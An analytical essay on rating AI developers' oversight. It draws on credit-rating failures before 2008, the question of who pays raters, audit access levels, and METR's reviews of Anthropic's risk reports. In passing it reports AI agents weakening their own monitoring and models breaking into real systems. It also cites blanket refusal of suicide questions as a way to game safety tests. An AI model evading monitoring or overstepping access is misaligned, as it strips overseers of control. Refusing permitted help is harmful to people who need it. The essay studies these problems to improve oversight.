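Raters can test a method on past failures of oversight, including some that involved older software. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers from 1999 to 2015, partly on the evidence of a faulty accounting system. A rater could apply today's method to the documents that existed in, say, 2003 and see whether it would have produced a low grade.

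The main danger in testing a rating on a past scandal is hindsight, because a rater who recognises the case will know which warning signs turned out to matter. Someone else should therefore choose the documents, remove the names and include organisations where nothing went wrong. These steps may not help if an AI model does the rating, because it may have learned about the scandal in training and recognise it from the details.

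The mix of cases can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose it gives low grades to eight of ten organisations that later failed and to four of ten that didn't, so two-thirds of the organisations with low grades failed. If only 20 of 1,000 real organisations will fail, the same method would give low grades to 16 of those 20 and to 392 of the other 980. Only about 4% of the organisations with low grades would fail.

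A result like that might justify inspecting those organisations more closely, but not shutting down their AI systems. Testing on old cases also can't show whether the method will detect a new kind of failure.

### The incidents of 2026 as a test

Raters could use the AI incidents of 2026 to check whether developers with better safety grades had fewer problems, but it is unclear whether anyone has done so. When Stelling and colleagues discuss how much companies could improve, they explicitly assume that better frameworks reduce risk and do not try to show it.

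A fair test would need grades from before the incidents. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, so comparing its grades with those incidents would be partly circular. A halo effect could make this worse if reviewers who had read about an incident also marked the company down on other indicators. The previous winter's grades would be better. Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. Their scores are early enough, but Anthropic's score describes a document the company no longer used for most of the year.

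The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as an incident and adjust for how much people use each developer's systems. For example, ten incidents in 100 million agent tasks is a lower rate than three in 10 million.

Differences in disclosure would be harder to correct. OpenAI published the two cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring, while a developer that never looked for such behaviour would have nothing to publish. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by counting only incidents that victims or outside investigators reported, or by having an independent laboratory review every developer's records with the same access.

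Even then, with only nine developers, the rank correlation between grades and incident rates would have to reach about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The test could therefore easily miss a weaker but useful relationship. Researchers could add evidence by repeating the test each year with new grades and incidents. They could also compare teams or products within each developer, if the companies allowed it.

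## Who should pay for ratings, and what keeps raters honest?

Companies that borrow pay for most of their own credit ratings, an arrangement called issuer-pays that gives an agency a reason to please the companies it grades. Defaults eventually expose an agency that is too generous. A rater of AI oversight might wait decades for comparable evidence, so whoever pays it could influence its grades for much longer before anyone noticed.

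### How mortgage ratings failed before 2008

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of American home loans at a time and sold securities backed by each pool. Holders of the junior securities took the first losses, and holders of the senior ones lost money only if losses grew very large. Banks then pooled junior securities from many deals into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and split these into layers in the same way. Agencies rated large senior layers of both products AAA.

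The safety of a CDO depends heavily on whether the securities it holds fail together. Suppose it holds five junior securities, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its senior layer loses money if at least three fail.

| Assumption about the five securities | Chance that the senior layer loses money |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.9% |
| There is a 10% chance of a national housing slump, in which each has a 64% chance of failing; otherwise each has a 4% chance | 7.5% |
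| They all fail together or not at all | 10% |

In all three rows, each security has a 10% chance of failing. An agency could therefore judge every security correctly and still get the senior layer's risk wrong by a factor of eight.

The agencies assumed too little correlation and underestimated how many homeowners would default if house prices fell across the whole country. Nate Silver (2012) writes in *The Signal and the Noise* that S&P put the five-year chance of default for a AAA-rated CDO at 0.12%. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted share. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the American government, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

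### Honest mistakes and business pressure

Some of this was error. According to the commission, Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) before it built a model specifically for them. Large banks also kept billions of dollars of the senior layers, which they probably would not have done if they had known the true risk. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* says the market was almost unanimous in its enthusiasm and admits that GlobalCapital's own coverage in 2007 was mostly glowing. Mortgages had a safe record, so nobody gave a warning when lenders began lending less carefully.

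Agencies departed from their own models in the sellers' favour, and error alone doesn't explain why. Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its main model supported. The deals with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades. When S&P settled American government lawsuits for $1.375 billion in 2015, it acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models.

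An older episode better isolates the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged borrowers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's tended to rate the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P started charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

Nobody can say how much of the 2008 ratings failure came from the housing data and how much from the agencies' incentives. An honest agency using the same data would probably still have rated many mortgage securities too highly. But it would have had less reason to loosen its standards further, or to delay a better model that might lose it business.

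### Rating shopping needs no dishonest rater

A borrower can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only the most favourable agency to publish its rating. Suppose three agencies are honest, and each is equally likely to be one notch too high, exactly right, or one notch too low. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is too high is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A borrower who publishes only the best opinion gets a rating that is two-thirds of a notch too high on average.

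The more raters disagree, the more a company gains by shopping for the highest rating. Credit agencies mostly agree, but ESG raters don't, and raters of AI developers have also differed widely. A developer free to choose its rater could get a grade several steps higher without changing anything it does.

A simple counter-measure is to use the middle of three ratings, which has no upward bias in the example. The Business Times describes a loan contract with a similar rule, under which Anthropic's lenders will release their guarantees and collateral if at least two of the three main agencies rate the company investment grade. The rule gives no protection if all three agencies err in the same direction, as they may have done before 2008. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA layers of CDOs rated by both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than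 layers rated by only one. If shopping had been the whole problem, a second rating should have helped. They concluded that each agency had relaxed its standards when its competitor was more lenient.

### Why issuer-pays survived

Defenders of issuer-pays point out that a rating is easy to copy, so if investors have to pay for it, many will wait for someone else to buy it. When borrowers pay, everyone can see the rating for free, including small investors. Borrowers also give the agency confidential forecasts that they would not hand to the public.

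Investors have conflicts of interest too, since a fund that owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade that forces it to sell. Charging investors also doesn't guarantee good conduct. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred Egan-Jones, which had mostly charged investors, from officially rating governments and asset-backed securities for 18 months. Egan-Jones had overstated its experience and let analysts help rate companies whose securities they owned.

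Issuer-pays ratings have worked reasonably well for ordinary companies, as the long default record shows. An agency has thousands of corporate clients and can risk losing one. But in mortgage securities, a few banks brought most of the deals and could redesign each one until it just qualified for the rating they wanted. AI safety ratings would look more like the mortgage market, with very few developers and one product that everyone wants to see pass.

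Reformers have had limited success. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board to assign agencies to new structured deals, so that sellers could no longer choose who rated them. Congress reduced this to a study, and the SEC did not adopt the plan. Another reform exposed agencies to lawsuits if sellers quoted their ratings in official offering documents. The agencies refused to let sellers quote them, sales of some new securities stalled, and the SEC waived the requirement to include ratings. The European Union went further on structured products by requiring two ratings for each product and, for some of the most complex, a change of agency every four years.

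### Banks press for investment grade

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying the main agencies to rate Anthropic and OpenAI investment grade as soon as they listed on the stock market. According to the South Korean journalist 최, in *돈 들어오니 '투자' 등급 달라…앤스로픽·오픈AI 주관사, 신평사 설득전*, the banks argue that the listings would bring in huge amounts of cash, and that a good rating would then give the companies access to an $11.7 trillion market for high-grade corporate bonds. Loss-making companies rarely get such a rating so early, and Meta, Netflix and Tesla each took more than ten years after listing to get one.

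Suppliers also have a stake in a developer's credit rating. Nvidia's $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio ends once OpenAI has an adequate rating of its own. A rating agency could therefore face pressure from a developer, its banks and its largest suppliers at once.

GlobalCapital sees a clear resemblance to the years before 2008, but notes that the flaws in mortgage securities were mostly hidden, whereas thousands of commentators have discussed the risks of AI companies. It expects pressure on raters to come as requests for new measures of creditworthiness that make these companies look better than cash flow and debt do.

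The lobbying does not show that the agencies gave in. A senior analyst told the Financial Times that both companies were still highly speculative and losing money. Bond managers still expected a speculative grade for Anthropic in late November. The Hindustan Times reports that junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals was trading at yields above 10%, so lenders were also judging the risk for themselves. But SpaceX, which was also losing money, got investment-grade ratings from all three agencies within weeks of listing in June, and its first bonds then immediately fell in price.

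### Who could pay for a safety rating?

A safety rating has no natural buyer, because the people it protects are scattered and mostly don't know they are at risk. Each possible payer would bias the rating in a different way.

| Payer | Why it might want an accurate rating | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Cautious customers may demand proof | They want high grades and may pick a lenient rater |
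| Liability insurers | A wrong grade could cost them claims | They can ignore any harm that their policies exclude |
| Investors | Accidents and lawsuits can hurt share prices | They may not care about harm to outsiders |
| Governments | They answer to the people at risk and can compel access | They may protect national champions or punish critics |
| Philanthropists | They don't need to sell the rating | Donors have opinions, and developers can refuse access |

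*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that philanthropy and payments from developers fund most outside assessment of AI today. It lists alternatives such as an industry levy or a pool of money run by a regulator, but recommends more research instead of choosing one.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a field experiment with the state's environmental regulator. For a random group of factories, they assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories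 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than oversight is. Still, the result favours funding ratings through a levy on developers and having an independent body choose the rater and recheck a sample of its work.

Auditing would cost little. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that a months-long audit of a developer would cost $1 million or more. Even at $5 million each, auditing nine developers would cost $45 million, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

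### Would insurers pay to learn about uninsured harm?

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that insurers seem like ideal payers because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The argument applies only to risks that insurers have agreed to cover.

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the policy wordings that insurers file with regulators. It finds a fragmented market in which some insurers exclude AI losses, while others amend their policies, offer explicit cover or don't mention AI. Since January 2026, for instance, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

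An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced, as happened with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that were not designed for cyber losses. The Lloyd's insurance market later required its insurers to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. An insurer that discovers unpriced AI cover can commission a rating and charge for the risk, but adding an exclusion is much cheaper.

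Insurers have less incentive to pay for audits when they cover only part of the loss. Suppose a failure of AI oversight would cost society $10 billion, has a 1% chance of happening each year, and would lead to only $50 million in insured claims. An audit that halved the chance would save society an average of $50 million a year and the insurer $250,000. If the audit cost $1 million, the insurer would refuse to pay for it, although society would gain fifty times the cost. If the policy excluded AI, the insurer would save nothing.

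Slow-onset hazards fit this pattern badly. Most policies last a year, and a skill that staff lose over ten years may never lead to a claim. RAND found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents and that intellectual property disputes dominate the lawsuits, so insurers who follow their own data will mostly focus elsewhere. But RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across many types of insurance at once, and an insurer worried about this might pay to find out how many of its clients could still work without a shared AI model. For other slow-onset hazards, governments would have to require cover or pay for the ratings themselves.

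### What an outside assessor can see

Even if whoever pays the rater is honest, the rater can reach the wrong answer when the developer chooses what the rater sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much access an auditor had and how much readers can rely on the result.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
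|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, from outside, with some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, some of their internals, decision records and staff in many roles | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
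| AAL-3 | Years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, only AAL-1 was practical. The paper recommends it as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer must pay.

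When rating oversight, an auditor could correctly find that a developer's main public product is well controlled but easily miss a riskier system that only its employees use. The levels address this mistake. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, and that their conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption, such as which version of a model is in use, stops being true.

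Higher levels would not automatically cover a gradual weakening of oversight. The paper explicitly leaves the gradual loss of people's skills outside its main focus, though it doesn't oppose auditing such risks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was the clearest example in 2026 of an outside reviewer with access to information the public didn't have. Anthropic publishes reports that make a case for how much risk its models pose, and METR reviewed several of them. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of the report and other private material.

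In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. A rater could express the same verdict by grading the risk and the evidence separately.

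Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based partly on examples that were unavailable to anyone grading the company from published documents.

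METR had much deeper access for the review it published in November. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR interviewed its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove private information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether it mattered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as stating that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore knew that important evidence was missing, but had to trust METR about its content.

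Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, because its first search had missed some of the files. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

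METR's independence is harder to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but receives access to AI companies' models and free use of them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. This last objection seems the strongest, because an assessor who needs permission for the next review has a reason to be lenient in this one, regardless of who funds it.

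Capacity is also a problem. In September, before METR published its last two reviews, Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, though he prefers the arrangement to having none. METR's critical findings suggest that he is right to prefer it, as long as nobody treats six people's work as a complete audit.

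### Which rules for raters would carry over?

In the United States, credit rating agencies must register with the SEC for their ratings to count for official purposes. Registered agencies must keep sales staff away from rating decisions, publish their default records, and re-examine the past work of any analyst who leaves for a company they rated. The SEC may not dictate agencies' methods. In the European Union, the European Securities and Markets Authority is the single regulator that supervises credit rating agencies, and it can fine them. Agencies there may not advise the companies they rate.

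All of these duties would suit a safety rater except publishing a default record, which does not exist for slow AI hazards. The rater could instead publish its scored short-term forecasts and the results when two inspectors grade the same office.

The EU's newer rules on ESG ratings, which began to apply in July 2026, require a provider to disclose whether its rating measures risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. A similar rule for AI would make it much harder to pass off a credit rating as a safety rating. Like the American rules, the EU rules let the provider choose its method, which is sensible while nobody knows which method is best.

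Limits on how much a rater depends on any one client would be harder to copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditing rules elsewhere treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A rater whose only clients were nine equally large developers would get 11% of its fees from each, which is over the lower limit. To stay under it, the rater would need other work or a shared pool of money. The paper also proposes a board to inspect auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

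Governments should be careful about writing grades into law. Before 2008, many rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so sellers needed high ratings even when investors doubted them. American law now requires regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. A rule that every hospital must buy AI with a Strong oversight grade would create the same pressure for easy grades, and a rater that refused to give them could lose its clients to one that did.

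### Raising the grade without lowering the hazard

Even a rater with no conflicts of interest can reward the wrong behaviour. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that safety tests can be easy to manipulate. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help people who need it.

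The home insurer has cheaper options than rebuilding its reviewers' skills. If it knows when the auditor will plant errors, it can bring in extra staff for that week. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors during the test and 20% in the other 51 weeks. The auditor reports 80%, but the true average is:

(1 × 80% + 51 × 20%) / 52 = 21%

An auditor who spreads the same number of planted errors over random days of the year would find roughly the true figure, at little extra cost.

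Other tricks need different defences:

- Reviewers may learn what planted errors look like. The auditor can copy real mistakes from old files, retire each one after use, and compare the catch rate with what turns up when someone reopens a random sample of closed cases.
- The company may move its riskiest decisions to a second AI system that nobody rates. The rater should ask for a list of every system in use and check it against computing bills or payment records.
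- Managers may define a "serious error" so narrowly that few qualify. The rater should write the definition and publish any change to it.
- A retired claims expert may return for the annual drill without AI. The rater can choose the staff who take part, from that day's rota.

A company that uses a second AI system to flag suspicious drafts for its reviewers is a harder case. The reviewers would catch more planted errors, and perhaps more real ones, so customers might benefit. But their own ability to judge the drafts could keep falling while the grade rose. The auditor should repeat part of the test with the second system switched off and publish both catch rates. If reviewers caught 85% of planted errors with the system on and 15% with it off, readers would know that the improvement depended on another AI system that somebody also has to oversee.
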